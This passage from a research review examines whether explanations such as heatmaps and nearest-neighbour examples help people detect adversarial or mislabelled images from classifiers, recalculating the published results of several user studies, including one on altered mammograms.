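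In all three experiments, people chose the version that the networks favoured slightly more often than chance. On average, they did so 3 to 5 percentage points more often than chance when both versions showed the target category, and 5 to 7 points more often in the other two experiments (95% confidence intervals). Even the weakest perturbation had a measurable effect. With that perturbation, in the experiment with two target categories, people gave the expected answer in 52% of trials, while a network that had not been used to compute the perturbation gave it in 85.3%.

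A shift from 50% to 52% interests vision scientists, but it would rarely mislead someone checking a label. The shift appeared when the object in the picture gave no reason to prefer either answer. When people classified single adversarial images, they made relatively few errors even at the limit of 16, the strength Nguyen and colleagues used. An explanation can therefore add little for users who already know what the object is.

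### Noticing that an image has been altered

A user can recognise the jeep without noticing anything wrong with the picture. Whether people notice an alteration depends on the method of attack. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) tested six attacks that are not bound by the usual limit on pixel changes and can, for instance, recolour parts of the scene. They asked 346 participants to rate how modified images looked, and counted an attack as imperceptible if its average rating was within 0.2 points of the average for real images. All six attacks failed this test.

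More careful attacks can escape notice. *IAP* (2025) proposes a method for hiding adversarial patches and reports a test with 28 people who had a background in machine learning. They saw each altered image beside its clean original and could pick one as altered, or answer that both looked clean or both looked altered. They identified the altered image in 94.5% of pairs for an older method and 4.2% for the new one. Ordinary users should find the task even harder because they have no clean copy to compare.

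Experts may do better with images from their own field. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) tested five breast radiologists on mammograms. The researchers inserted signs of cancer into normal mammograms and removed them from mammograms of patients with cancer. They did this with generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce images while another learns to tell them from real ones. The changes reversed the AI model's diagnosis for 251 (69%) of the 363 images it had originally classified correctly, including 42 of the 44 with signs of cancer removed and 209 of the 319 with signs inserted.

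The radiologists worked through five sessions and, in three of them, had to say whether each image was real:

1. They looked at 100 images that they knew were real.
2. They judged another 100 real images without knowing that all were real.
3. They judged 436 images, about half of them altered.
4. For training, they studied 100 sets, each with a real image, its altered version and a picture of the difference between the two. Nobody gave them further guidance.
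5. They judged 440 new images, again about half of them altered.

The results before and after training (sessions 3 and 5), for the higher of two image resolutions, were as follows.

| Radiologist (years of experience) | Altered images recognised, before | Altered images recognised, after | Real images recognised, before | Real images recognised, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
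| 2 (13) | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 3 (12) | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 4 (7) | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| 5 (under 1) | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

On average, the radiologists recognised 46% of the altered images before training and 49% afterwards, while their average for real images fell from 83% to 78% (calculated here from the published rates). Radiologist 2's results show why both rates matter. After training, this reader caught many more altered images but also mistook about half of the real ones for fakes. Sensitivity ($d'$), also calculated here, was 0.41 before training and 0.36 after, so the training seems to have made this reader more inclined to call an image fake but no better at telling fakes from real images. Only radiologist 3 judged more images correctly overall, improving from 67% to 75%. Five people are too few to show what training does in general, and Zhou and colleagues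 suspect that better training would help.

Suspicion led to errors even in the second session, where every image was real. Three of the five radiologists failed to recognise at least 40% of the images as real.

The altered mammograms also differ from the jeep image, in which a user who ignores the label can still see the jeep despite the small perturbation. Once a program has removed the signs of a tumour, a radiologist who ignores the AI model and reads the image carefully may still find nothing. "No cancer" is then a reasonable description of the image but a wrong diagnosis for the patient. Zhou and colleagues expect an expert to catch faint noise more easily than this kind of change, because the AI model's wrong diagnosis would not match what the image still shows.

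Without help, people can often name the object in an adversarial image and can sometimes guess the classifier's error, but they don't reliably notice tampering. None of these experiments showed people the classifier's label and asked whether they would accept it, so the results don't show how many users would reject a wrong label based on what they see.

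## Agreement studies: do explanations make a wrong label look right?

Stock and Cisse ran the only agreement task among the experiments that test explanations directly on adversarial images. Raters accepted 22.0% of the adversarial labels when they saw the whole picture and 30.8% when they saw an explanation instead. Stock and Cisse present the increase as a benefit, writing that explanations mitigate the impact of the classifier's errors on the end user. But it looks more like a drawback for a user whose job is to catch those errors.

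### The numbers behind the increase

Stock and Cisse took 20 of the 1,000 ImageNet categories and attacked the pictures that their ResNet-101 had classified correctly. They report that the attack lowered the network's accuracy on ImageNet's validation set from 77.31% to 7.96%. Five Amazon Mechanical Turk workers judged each altered picture, and the wrong label counted as accepted if at least four called it relevant.

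The results also include a "rectified" error rate, which treats every accepted label as correct.

| What raters saw | Adversarial labels accepted | Error rate | Rectified error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 22.01% | 92.04% | 76.78% |
| Eight LIME patches | 30.80% | 92.04% | 70.68% |

At first the columns don't seem to match. Subtracting 22.01 from 92.04 gives 70.03, which is well below 76.78 and happens to be close to the figure for the other condition. The explanation is that the percentages refer to different sets of pictures. Raters judged only the pictures that the attack had turned from right to wrong, which make up 77.31 − 7.96 = 69.35% of the total. The rectified error rates follow from this share (calculated here from the published figures):

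$$92.04 - 0.2201 \times 69.35 = 76.78$$

$$92.04 - 0.3080 \times 69.35 = 70.68$$

The network had already misclassified another 22.69% of the pictures before the attack. Raters did not judge these in the adversarial experiment, so they still count as errors in the calculation.

However, the network's accuracy on the whole validation set, with all 1,000 categories, is also 77.31%, while the raters saw pictures from only 20 categories. The rectified error rates therefore seem to extend the raters' opinions about those 20 categories to the other 980, and Stock and Cisse do not say how they chose the 20. The shares of accepted labels don't depend on this step, so they are safer to use.

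Because of the four-out-of-five rule, even these shares are a poor guide to how much any one person's opinion changed. If all the pictures were equally convincing, a rise in each rater's chance of saying yes from about 52.5% to about 58% would be enough to produce the two results (also calculated here). Some labels were surely much more convincing than others, so the average change could be larger or smaller.

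### Labels that name something in the picture

Stock and Cisse base their favourable view of agreement on another experiment in the same paper, in which raters judged the mistakes that networks made on unaltered ImageNet pictures, with the same question and four-out-of-five rule. Raters accepted 58% of the ResNet-101's wrong labels (calculated from the published error rates), and all five raters said yes to 40% of the wrong labels. Counting the accepted labels as correct lowers the network's error rate from 22.69% to 9.47%. For three other networks, raters accepted between 43% and 52% of the wrong labels.

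The reason lies largely in how researchers built ImageNet. They searched the web for pictures of a category, and workers confirmed that each picture contained an object of that category. Nobody recorded what else was in it. If the official label is "airliner" and the network answers "wing", the answer counts as an error even though the wing is in plain view. In most of the cases Stock and Cisse show, the predicted object was also present, so the official error rate seems to understate the networks' accuracy.

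They apply the same reasoning to adversarial images. They say raters accepted 22% of the adversarial labels on whole pictures because the label often names something a person can identify in the picture, such as the red cross in the jeep picture.

But with the same network, question and rule, raters accepted only 22% of the adversarial labels, compared with 58% of the labels from ordinary mistakes. The comparison is rough because the adversarial pictures came from only 20 categories. Still, at least two of the five raters failed to endorse the label for 78% of the altered pictures, which suggests that most adversarial labels were not overlooked second answers.

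The attacks could produce any wrong label, which probably made the labels more acceptable to raters. Stock and Cisse left out targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance, partly because these often require larger changes to the picture. If an attacker wanted the jeep classified as a teapot, the red cross would not support that label, and fewer raters would probably call "teapot" relevant. The shares of 22% and 31% are therefore a poor guide to targeted attacks.

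### Two readings of "mitigation"

Stock and Cisse looked more closely at pictures whose adversarial labels raters accepted when they saw the explanation but mostly rejected when they saw the whole picture. They describe two effects. In a picture that the network labelled "tripod", the patches revealed the object that supported the label. In pictures labelled "torch" and "honeycomb", the patches made the scene ambiguous, so the label seemed plausible even though it did not seem correct for the whole picture.

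The tripod example supports their reading. If the explanation draws attention to a real tripod that raters had overlooked, "tripod" is a reasonable label for the picture, and the raters who changed their minds learned something true. How much this helps depends on what the label is for. Filing the picture under "tripod" in a photo library does its users no harm, but reporting a jeep as an ambulance because it has a red cross on it may do a lot of harm, even if every rater agrees that red crosses are associated with ambulances.

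The torch and honeycomb examples are harder to defend. Stock and Cisse say that the whole picture contained enough information to reject the label, and that the explanation removed some of it. Raters who then accept the label do so because they can no longer see that it is wrong. Stock and Cisse do not report how many pictures were like the tripod example and how many were like the honeycomb, so it is impossible to tell how much of the increase of 8.8 percentage points came from raters realizing that the label fits better than they had thought.

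A more basic problem with the rectified error rate is that it can improve only if people accept more adversarial labels. If the explanations had worked perfectly as a safeguard, every rater would have realised that every adversarial label was wrong, and the rate would have been 92.04%, the worst possible score. If the explanations had instead led the raters to accept every adversarial label, the rate would have dropped to 22.69%, as if the attack had never happened. The measure makes some sense for studying how unreasonable a network's mistakes are, but when used to judge whether explanations make users safer, it gives better scores to worse safeguards.

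Later researchers have tended to take the less favourable view. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024), a review of user studies on saliency maps, cites the result as a case of uncritical agreement with wrong AI predictions. This reading fits the numbers better, although "uncritical" may be unfair to raters who saw eight fragments of a picture and had not been told of any attack.

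### What the experiment left out

The increase is probably not due to chance, although Stock and Cisse report no significance test and don't give the number of pictures. If the two conditions were independent samples, a difference this large would be significant at the 5% level with about 190 pictures in each. The validation set contains 50 pictures per category, so 20 categories would supply 1,000. If these categories were typical, the attack would have newly fooled the network on roughly 690 of those pictures (all calculated here). However, the same workers may have judged many pictures, and a few lenient workers in the explanation condition could have contributed to the difference. A proper test would have to account for this.

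The lack of correctly labelled pictures matters more, since the fragments may simply have made people more lenient. They may even have made right and wrong labels harder to tell apart, in which case agreement with correct labels would have fallen. In their study of ordinary mistakes, Stock and Cisse compared the answers to more than 500 questions with their own judgments and found almost no labels that the four-out-of-five rule had wrongly accepted. They mention no such check for the cropped adversarial pictures, where the rule seems most likely to fail.

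The experiment also lacked a condition that showed the explanation beside the whole picture. If people who saw both still accepted more adversarial labels than people who saw no explanation, the explanation itself would have to be the reason, because none of the picture would be hidden. Without that condition, the result shows only that people find wrong labels more acceptable when they see just the evidence for them.

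### Tolerance for misread digits

Experiments with handwritten digits come closer to this missing condition because participants could see the whole digit along with the explanation, though the errors were ordinary AI mistakes and involved no attack. Kenny and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge a neural network's labels for digits from the standard MNIST dataset, with or without nearest-neighbour explanations. According to *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (Ford and Keane, 2022), people who saw explanations judged wrong labels to be "less incorrect" but still recognised them as wrong. The explanations had no similar effect on correct labels. Ford and Keane write that the explanations "partly mitigated people's perception of errors", which is nearly Stock and Cisse's wording and has the same ambiguity.

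*Play MNIST For Me!* (2020), by Ford, Kenny and Keane, reports two experiments with 349 participants in total. In both, people who saw example-based explanations considered the wrong labels more correct. As the classifier's error rate rose above 4%, people trusted it less and found it less reasonable.

The effect may be harmless if people still recognise the labels as wrong, but an average rating doesn't show whether they do. Suppose the average rating of wrong labels rises by 0.2 on a five-point scale of correctness. A fifth of the ratings could have moved from 1 to 2, in which case hardly anyone would act on the wrong label. The same rise could also come from 5% of the ratings moving from 1 to 5, which would mean that the explanation fully convinced those participants. Kenny and colleagues found no similar effect on right labels, which suggests that people did not become more lenient in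 general. This is only limited evidence, because correctly labelled digits probably scored close to the maximum already and had little room to rise.

The effect also might not carry over to adversarial images. When a network misreads a digit that hasn't been attacked, it is often partly because the handwriting is unclear. A sloppy 4 that the network reads as a 9 may look like the 9s in the explanation, which would explain why people judge the mistake more kindly. A neatly written 4 would usually still look like a 4 after an attack, so showing three 9s beside it might make the mistake look worse.

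Ford and Keane then studied what happens when people don't know the symbols. They showed 96 native English speakers two sets of digits, the familiar ones from MNIST and the digits of Kannada, a language of southern India. Before each set, participants saw an average image of every digit with its name. They then rated 21 labels per set, 12 right and 9 wrong, each explained by three nearest neighbours. The networks were about 96% accurate, so Ford and Keane had to run them several times to collect enough mistakes.

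| | Familiar digits | Unfamiliar digits |
|---|---|---|
| Average correctness rating, right labels | 4.80 | 4.26 |
| Average correctness rating, wrong labels | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| Right labels recognised as right | almost 100% | 90% |
| Wrong labels recognised as wrong | 77% | 43% |
| Helpfulness of the explanation, right labels | 4.77 | 4.37 |
| Helpfulness of the explanation, wrong labels | 3.49 | 3.71 |
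| Seconds per item, right labels | 11.5 | 13.3 |
| Seconds per item, wrong labels | 15.4 | 15.4 |

Ford and Keane counted a rating of 4 or 5 as judging the label right, and a rating of 1 or 2 as judging it wrong. They seem to have left out neutral ratings, because 96 people rating 12 items would give 1,152 ratings, but the totals for right labels are 1,144 and 1,097. If they did the same for wrong labels, 57% of the non-neutral ratings of wrong labels for Kannada digits judged the label right.

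On that assumption, sensitivity ($d'$) was about 3.4 for the familiar digits and 1.1 for the unfamiliar ones. Response bias ($c$), where a positive value means a tendency to accept labels, was about 1.0 and 0.7 respectively (both measures calculated here from the published rates). Participants leaned towards accepting labels with both sets of digits, but they were much less able to tell right labels from wrong ones with the unfamiliar set. Carelessness is an unlikely reason, since they spent as long on the wrong Kannada labels as on the wrong MNIST labels.

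They also rated the explanations for wrong Kannada labels as fairly helpful (3.71 out of 5), even though they missed more than half of the errors. Ford and Keane suspect that explanations can mislead people in this situation. This is plausible, because people have to know which differences between symbols matter to judge whether three training images support a label. An English reader knows that a 2 with an extra loop is still a 2, but someone new to Kannada digits doesn't know which variations leave a digit unchanged.

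Ford and Keane also conclude that explanations did not help people spot errors in the unfamiliar Kannada digits. Their experiment can't show this, because every item came with an explanation, so it didn't measure how many wrong labels people would have recognised without one. The doctoral thesis *Effects of Error & Expertise on Example-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) continues this line of work and proposes a method that adapts the nearest-neighbour explanations to help users who face errors or lack expertise.

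### Explanations that make no sense to people

In the studies so far, the explanations contained something a person could take as a reason for the label, such as a red cross or a similar digit. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, examined what happens when explanations lack such a reason. They had 60 students review a simulated classifier of cats and dogs with handmade explanations. "Strong" explanations highlighted features such as eyes, ears and paws, while "weak" ones highlighted the background or a nondescript patch of fur. The researchers first tested the explanations on 14 people and revised or dropped any that these people did not rate as intended at least 80% of the time.

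Each participant saw 40 pictures labelled by a classifier that was right on either 95% or 70% of them. Depending on the participant, the labels came with strong explanations, weak explanations or none. Because people can easily tell cats from dogs, participants could see for themselves how often the labels were right. They then looked at 50 new pictures, without labels or explanations, and predicted for each one whether the classifier would get it right, before estimating the classifier's accuracy as a percentage.

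People who had seen weak explanations expected significantly more failures in the new pictures than people who had seen strong explanations or none. The type of explanation accounted for 28.5% of the variation in the gap between these predictions and the accuracy participants had observed. People also gave lower direct estimates of accuracy after weak explanations than after none. Strong explanations did not raise people's opinion of the classifier compared with no explanation, but with about 20 people for each type of explanation, the experiment could easily have missed a modest increase.

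This result concerns participants' general opinion of the classifier, not their agreement with a particular wrong label. Nourani and colleagues asked participants after every picture whether they agreed with the label, but mainly to keep them attentive, and did not report the answers. Those answers could have shown whether highlighted ears and whiskers ever led someone to accept "cat" for a dog, although the task was so easy that there would probably have been few such cases.

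An explanation can make sense to people even when the label is wrong, so it may not help them spot an adversarial image. The patch with the red cross would count as a strong explanation for "ambulance" and gives a user who sees the altered jeep picture no particular reason for suspicion. The user might well become suspicious if the explanation highlighted a patch of sky instead. But in Nourani and colleagues' experiment, weak explanations also made participants underestimate a classifier they had just watched label 38 of 40 pictures correctly.

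## Accept-or-reject studies: do explanations help people catch the error?

Unlike Stock and Cisse, Nguyen and colleagues showed explanations beside the whole picture and asked people whether the label was right. Their experiment is the most direct test of explanations as a safeguard against adversarial images. Explanations may have helped people catch a few more of the wrong labels on adversarial images of everyday objects, but when the images showed dog breeds, people caught fewer with explanations than without them.

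### Who took part and what they saw

The experiment had 320 lay participants, all native English speakers recruited online. 161 judged ImageNet pictures and 159 judged pictures from Stanford Dogs, a collection of dog photographs sorted by breed. The instructions introduced the classifier as a robot called Sam. Participants practised on five pictures with feedback, then answered yes-or-no questions such as "Is this basset?" without feedback.

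A third of the 450 pictures from each collection were adversarial, and every participant saw a random mix. All five groups saw the label and the confidence score, and four also saw either a Grad-CAM heatmap, an Extremal Perturbation heatmap, the placebo map of the most conspicuous object, or three nearest neighbours.

Before each picture, participants were asked whether they were familiar with the predicted category. They said they were in 79% of the ImageNet trials but only 43% of the dog trials (calculated here from the published counts). The researchers also left out dog pictures that the classifier had labelled as something other than a dog, because people could often reject those at once. The dog experiment therefore tests whether people can tell breeds apart, which is much harder than noticing that a dog has been labelled as an object.

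### Everyday objects

The paper states the rejection rate for nearest neighbours on adversarial ImageNet images, 75.07%, and shows the other groups in a chart. Averages in the appendix give the same information, because a third of the images were adversarial. People who saw only the confidence score were right on 72.44% of all trials and on 73.17% of the trials with unaltered photographs. On adversarial images, they must then have been right on about

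$$3 \times 72.44 - 2 \times 73.17 \approx 71\%$$

For nearest neighbours, this calculation gives 75.1%, which matches the published figure. Because the mix was random, a group's share of adversarial trials may not have been exactly a third, but this would usually change the results by no more than about one percentage point. The table combines these derived rates with the published rates for unaltered photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly. Sensitivity ($d'$) and response bias ($c$) were also calculated for this report, from the unrounded rates.

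| Shown with label and score (ImageNet) | Adversarial labels rejected | Right labels rejected | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 71% | 14% | 1.62 | 0.26 |
| Grad-CAM | 70% | 11% | 1.76 | 0.36 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 75% | 13% | 1.78 | 0.22 |
| Placebo map | 72% | 16% | 1.56 | 0.21 |
| Nearest neighbours | 75% | 11% | 1.92 | 0.28 |

People who saw nearest neighbours rejected about 4 percentage points more adversarial labels than people who saw only the score. They also wrongly rejected fewer correct labels, so they weren't simply more suspicious. People who saw Extremal Perturbation rejected adversarial labels at about the same rate as those who saw nearest neighbours. Grad-CAM did not help people reject adversarial labels, though its users wrongly rejected fewer correct ones.

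The 4-point gain could easily be due to chance. The group with only the score made about 300 judgments of adversarial images, and the group with nearest neighbours made about 340. If all judgments were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 11. Reliably detecting a true difference of this size would take roughly 1,850 judgments per group. The increase in $d'$, from 1.62 to 1.92, is closer to significance, with an interval from about −0.02 to 0.63, but judgments by the same person are not independent, so the real intervals are wider (all calculated here). Nearest neighbours plausibly help a little with familiar objects, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

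Participants rejected 71% of the adversarial labels without any explanation, so most of the protection came from their own judgment. They rejected only 61% of the wrong labels on unaltered photographs. The difference may arise because the classifier's ordinary mistakes tend to involve pictures that are hard for people too, or whose official label is debatable, while an attack can also make it mislabel a clear picture. Adversarial labels may therefore be among the easier errors to spot for people who know the objects.

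### Dog breeds

On dogs, the group that saw only the confidence score caught the most adversarial labels.

| Shown with label and score (dogs) | Adversarial labels rejected | Right labels rejected | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 68% | 25% | 1.16 | 0.10 |
| Grad-CAM | 65% | 22% | 1.15 | 0.19 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 59% | 21% | 1.02 | 0.30 |
| Placebo map | 67% | 29% | 1.00 | 0.06 |
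| Nearest neighbours | 58% | 20% | 1.03 | 0.31 |

(All figures are calculated here in the same way as for ImageNet.)

On the dog images, nearest neighbours and Extremal Perturbation each lowered accuracy by about 10 points. This loss is harder to attribute to chance than the gain on ImageNet. For nearest neighbours, the 95% interval runs from 3 to 18 points if the judgments are independent, and from about 1 to 19 if answers by the same person have a correlation of 0.05. But the researchers tested four kinds of display on two collections, and one of eight comparisons may well look significant by chance. The dog result would not be significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons that also allowed for the correlation.

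But the same thing happened with the classifier's ordinary mistakes on dogs. People who saw only the score rejected 42% of those wrong labels, while those who saw nearest neighbours or Extremal Perturbation rejected 33% and 32%. The participants were the same, so this isn't fully independent confirmation, but the images were different and unaltered. The drop in rejections therefore seems to have more to do with unfamiliar breeds than with the adversarial perturbation.

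Most of the effect was a change in how readily people accepted labels. If showing nearest neighbours had left people's sensitivity ($d'$) at 1.16 and only moved their threshold from 0.10 to 0.31, the rejection rate would still have fallen from 68% to about 61%, or about 8 points of the 10-point drop. The 0.13 drop in $d'$ is well within chance. With Grad-CAM, the effect was nearly all bias, since $d'$ hardly changed and people accepted slightly more of both the right and the wrong labels. None of the explanations made people better at telling right breeds from wrong ones.

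The placebo map did better than the two real saliency maps at getting people to reject adversarial labels. In the cases Nguyen and colleagues examined, it marked the dog's whole body or something irrelevant, and they think participants rejected labels because the map looked poor. They call this improvement unintentional. Participants who saw the placebo map also rejected the most right labels (29%) and had the lowest $d'$ of any group, so a bad map mostly made people more willing to reject any label.

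Being readier to accept labels helps in ordinary use. Nguyen and colleagues estimated how accurately each group would judge labels if the unaltered dog pictures came in their natural proportions, in which the classifier is usually right and confident. People shown nearest neighbours would judge 82.9% of the labels correctly, and people shown only the confidence score 76.5%. A program that accepts every label with a score above 0.5 would reach 81.1%. By this estimate, having people check the dog labels would improve on the program only if they saw nearest neighbours, yet people shown that display caught the fewest adversarial labels.

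Together, the two results imply that showing nearest neighbours would lower overall accuracy on dogs only if more than about 38% of the pictures were adversarial (calculated here). That is not enough to make them a good safeguard, because overall accuracy counts a missed attack and a false alarm as equally bad, and an organisation that fears attacks presumably considers a missed attack worse. If such an organisation tested the displays only on ordinary pictures, it could choose the one that performs worst under attack.

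### Lorikeets and Shetland sheepdogs

Nguyen and colleagues looked at individual pictures to explain the difference between the two collections. An untargeted attack often moves the label to a similar category. In one ImageNet picture, it changed the label of a bee eater to "lorikeet". Both are colourful birds, and a heatmap that highlights part of the bird fits either name. The nearest neighbours showed lorikeets, whose blue and orange pattern doesn't occur in bee eaters. With a barracouta, a sea fish that the classifier labelled "tench", people could compare the skin patterns.

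The attack on a picture of a collie produced the label "Shetland sheepdog". The heatmaps highlighted the face, where many people would look to recognise a dog, and the nearest neighbours were pictures of dogs that resemble small collies. A breeder might notice the differences, but most people would see three similar pictures and accept the label. In both cases, the nearest neighbours gave users something to compare with the picture, which helps if they can see a difference and know that it matters.

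This account is plausible, and it fits Ford and Keane's finding that people missed more wrong labels when they didn't know the digits. But the evidence is thin. The researchers selected the bee eater because people with nearest neighbours had rejected the label while people with maps had not. Only about two people in each group saw any given picture, so among 150 adversarial images, some would show this pattern by chance. Another example, a cocker spaniel that the classifier labelled "bedlington terrier", doesn't fit the account well. The paper describes the neighbours as images of an almost identical breed, but a typical Bedlington terrier has a woolly coat and looks rather different from a spaniel.

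It is also unclear whether it matters that the examples are the nearest images rather than random ones. For the bee eater, the three random lorikeets that every group had seen beforehand would show the blue and orange pattern just as well, and the nearest ones should if anything look more like the bee eater. The benefit on ImageNet, if it is real, may come from having examples beside the picture, where people can compare them. A group shown three random examples beside the picture would have tested this.

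Nguyen and colleagues found little or no correlation between how precisely a heatmap marked the object and how accurate people were. They used three standard measures of how well a heatmap locates the object, and tested the 150 pictures per collection that the classifier had labelled correctly. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation was between 0.15 and 0.22. In all other cases it was close to zero. The bee eater example suggests why, since a heatmap can outline the bird perfectly without giving any information about its species.

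### Experts with the same pictures

Lay users may not know how to read a heatmap, so the researchers repeated the ImageNet experiment with 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning and computer vision. Five worked with Grad-CAM and six with nearest neighbours, and all were very familiar with the method they used.

| | Lay users, adversarial | Experts, adversarial | Experts, unaltered photographs |
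|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 70% | 69.57% (32 of 46) | 67.31% (70 of 104) |
| Nearest neighbours | 75% | 73.44% (47 of 64) | 78.45% (91 of 116) |

The experts did no better on adversarial images than the lay users, and nearest neighbours again came out slightly ahead. With 46 and 64 judgments, however, the 95% interval for the difference between the two methods runs from 13 points in favour of Grad-CAM to 21 points in favour of nearest neighbours (calculated here). There was no expert group without explanations, so the experiment can't show whether either method helped experts. It does suggest that understanding Grad-CAM doesn't give people a large advantage in spotting adversarial labels. Nobody has tested the expertise that would have helped with the dog images, which is knowledge of breeds. The researchers note that someone with that knowledge might have done better, and that it is unknown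 how useful explanations would be to such a person.

Participants' own opinion of their knowledge is a poor guide to their accuracy. People can evidently know what a collie is without being able to tell it from a Shetland sheepdog. On dogs, people who saw only the score judged 61.9% of the labels correctly when they said they knew the breed, and 61.6% when they said they didn't. With nearest neighbours, accuracy was slightly lower for breeds that participants claimed to know (56.4% against 57.8%).

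### Later experiments on unaltered pictures

A limited search found no later accept-or-reject experiments with perturbed images, either with newer classifiers or with vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. The closest follow-ups test new explanations on unaltered images.

Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, tried to fix the weakness that nearest neighbours had shown on dogs. Showing a whole training image doesn't tell the user which parts of it count. Their classifiers therefore compare pictures patch by patch:

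1. The classifier finds the 50 training images that are most similar to the new picture as a whole.
2. It divides the new picture into a grid of 7 by 7 patches and looks for corresponding patches in each of the 50 images.
3. It ranks the 50 images again by their five most important matching pairs of patches, and the most common category among the top 20 becomes the label.
4. The user sees up to five of the training images from that category, with boxes that mark the matching patches.

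In one example, an ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier labelled an ibex "parachute" because the picture had clouds and blue sky, as many pictures of parachutes do. The patch-based classifier mostly matched parts of the animal and got the label right.

The human experiment used ImageNet validation pictures and test pictures from CUB, a collection of bird photos covering 200 species. About 60 people saw each kind of explanation for each collection. Half of the labels were wrong, and none of the errors came from an attack. The two versions of the new method, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, differ in how they match the patches. The results for birds follow.

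| Shown with label and score (birds) | Wrong labels rejected | Right labels rejected | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 41% | 10% | 1.05 | 0.75 |
| Nearest neighbours | 33% | 4% | 1.35 | 1.11 |
| Matching patches (EMD-Corr) | 50% | 15% | 1.04 | 0.51 |
| Matching patches (CHM-Corr) | 53% | 14% | 1.17 | 0.50 |

(Some rejection rates and all values of $d'$ and $c$ are calculated here from the published accuracies.)

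Nearest neighbours again made people miss more errors. On birds, people who saw them rejected 33% of the wrong labels, while people who saw no explanation rejected 41%. This drop of 8 points is similar to the drops on dogs, which were 9 points for ordinary errors and about 10 for adversarial ones. Because the bird result came from different participants and a different classifier, it is good evidence that nearest neighbours make lay users more accepting when the categories look alike. Each group made nearly 900 judgments of wrong labels, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

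Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen conclude that nearest neighbours "fool" users into trusting wrong decisions. In signal-detection terms, nearest neighbours raised people's threshold for rejecting a label without making their judgment worse. People rejected only 4% of right labels, and their $d'$ was the highest in the table, though such a low false-alarm rate makes that estimate sensitive to the exact shape of the bell curves. Matching patches lowered the threshold, so people caught 9 to 12 percentage points more of the errors than without an explanation, but they also rejected 4 to 5 points more of the right labels, with little or no gain in sensitivity.

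The researchers offer two reasons for this. The patch-based method tends to pick a more varied set of images, which gives users more evidence against a wrong label. For example, both kinds of classifier mislabelled a bird of the genus *Sayornis* as "Olive Sided Flycatcher". All four people who saw nearest neighbours accepted the label, and all three who saw matching patches rejected it. The boxes may also raise doubts by exposing matches between uninformative bits of background. The placebo map may raise doubts too, but here they would be justified, because a match based on background is a real flaw in the classifier's reasoning. The boxes do seem to matter, since accuracy on birds fell from 69.7% to 65.7% for CHM-Corr and from 67.6% to 64.1% for EMD-Corr when the researchers showed the same kind of explanation without them.

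On ImageNet, people shown any of the explanations were less accurate than people shown none. Those who saw only the label and score of a ResNet-50 were right in 81.6% of trials, compared with 75.8% for those shown nearest neighbours and 77.2% and 78.9% for the two groups shown matching patches. In the earlier experiment, nearest neighbours had raised accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs from 73.2% to 76.6%. The groups in the later experiment are hard to compare, because each judged the output of a different classifier on different pictures, and some sets may have been easier. Still, the later result is another reason not to rely on the 4-point gain for adversarial images.

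Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen also tested their classifiers on attacked images, but without human participants. One test used an adversarial patch, a small region pasted into a photograph to make a ResNet-50 answer "toaster". The patch lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy to 55.0%, while CHM-Corr scored 59.9%. On DAmageNet, a set of 50,000 perturbed ImageNet pictures, the ResNet-50 got 5.9% right and CHM-Corr 8.1%. The new classifiers resist these attacks slightly better, but they still get more than nine in ten DAmageNet pictures wrong. It is still unknown whether the boxes would help a user notice those failures. The toaster patch seems a promising case, because a box drawn around it might reveal the attack.

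Explanations can also show examples from more than one category. A user who sees only Shetland sheepdogs beside the collie cannot tell that collies look even more like it. *PCNN* (2023) describes explanations that show nearest neighbours from several of the classifier's likely categories. In an accept-or-reject task on CUB birds, people's accuracy was 64.6% with these explanations and 54.6% with neighbours from the predicted category alone. People also accepted fewer labels, so part of the improvement may again come from a shift in threshold. This approach seems well suited to the collie if "collie" is still among the likely categories after the attack. A strong attack could push it far down the list, and then all the alternatives shown would be wrong.

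### Explanations without the label

In all these experiments, participants could read the label and may have rejected it without using the explanation. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) removed this possibility by hiding the category names, so its 950 participants, in 19 studies of 50 people each, had to rely on the explanation. The images came from the CUB test set and the ImageNet validation set, and none were adversarial.

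In the first task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that it was correct. Kim and colleagues call this an agreement task, but it is included here because participants judged correctness. With Grad-CAM, people believed 72.4% of the right predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones on birds, and 70.8% and 55.2% on ImageNet. These rates correspond to a $d'$ of only 0.15 for birds and 0.42 for ImageNet (calculated here), far below the values of 1 to 2 that people reached when they could read the label. A Grad-CAM heatmap alone thus gives people very little information for recognising an error. With three other kinds of explanation, participants believed 54% to 63% of the wrong bird predictions.

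Kim and colleagues describe this as confirmation bias and say that explanations lead people to trust a prediction even when it is wrong. Their data show that people tended to believe the predictions, but not that the explanations caused this. Showing the cause would require a comparison group without explanations, which the design rules out because that group would have had no basis for judging the predictions. The low $d'$ holds whether or not the explanations caused people to believe the predictions.

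In the second task, participants saw four heatmaps for the same picture, each for a different unnamed category, and had to pick the one for the correct category. With Grad-CAM on birds, they succeeded in 71.2% of cases when the classifier was right and 26.4% when it was wrong, which is about what guessing would give. On ImageNet, success fell from 51.2% to 30.0%. Evidently, the heatmap for the correct category stands out when the classifier is right but not when it is wrong. This suggests that, for the altered jeep, showing the "jeep" heatmap next to the "ambulance" one would not necessarily help unless the heatmaps were labelled and users could judge the picture for themselves.

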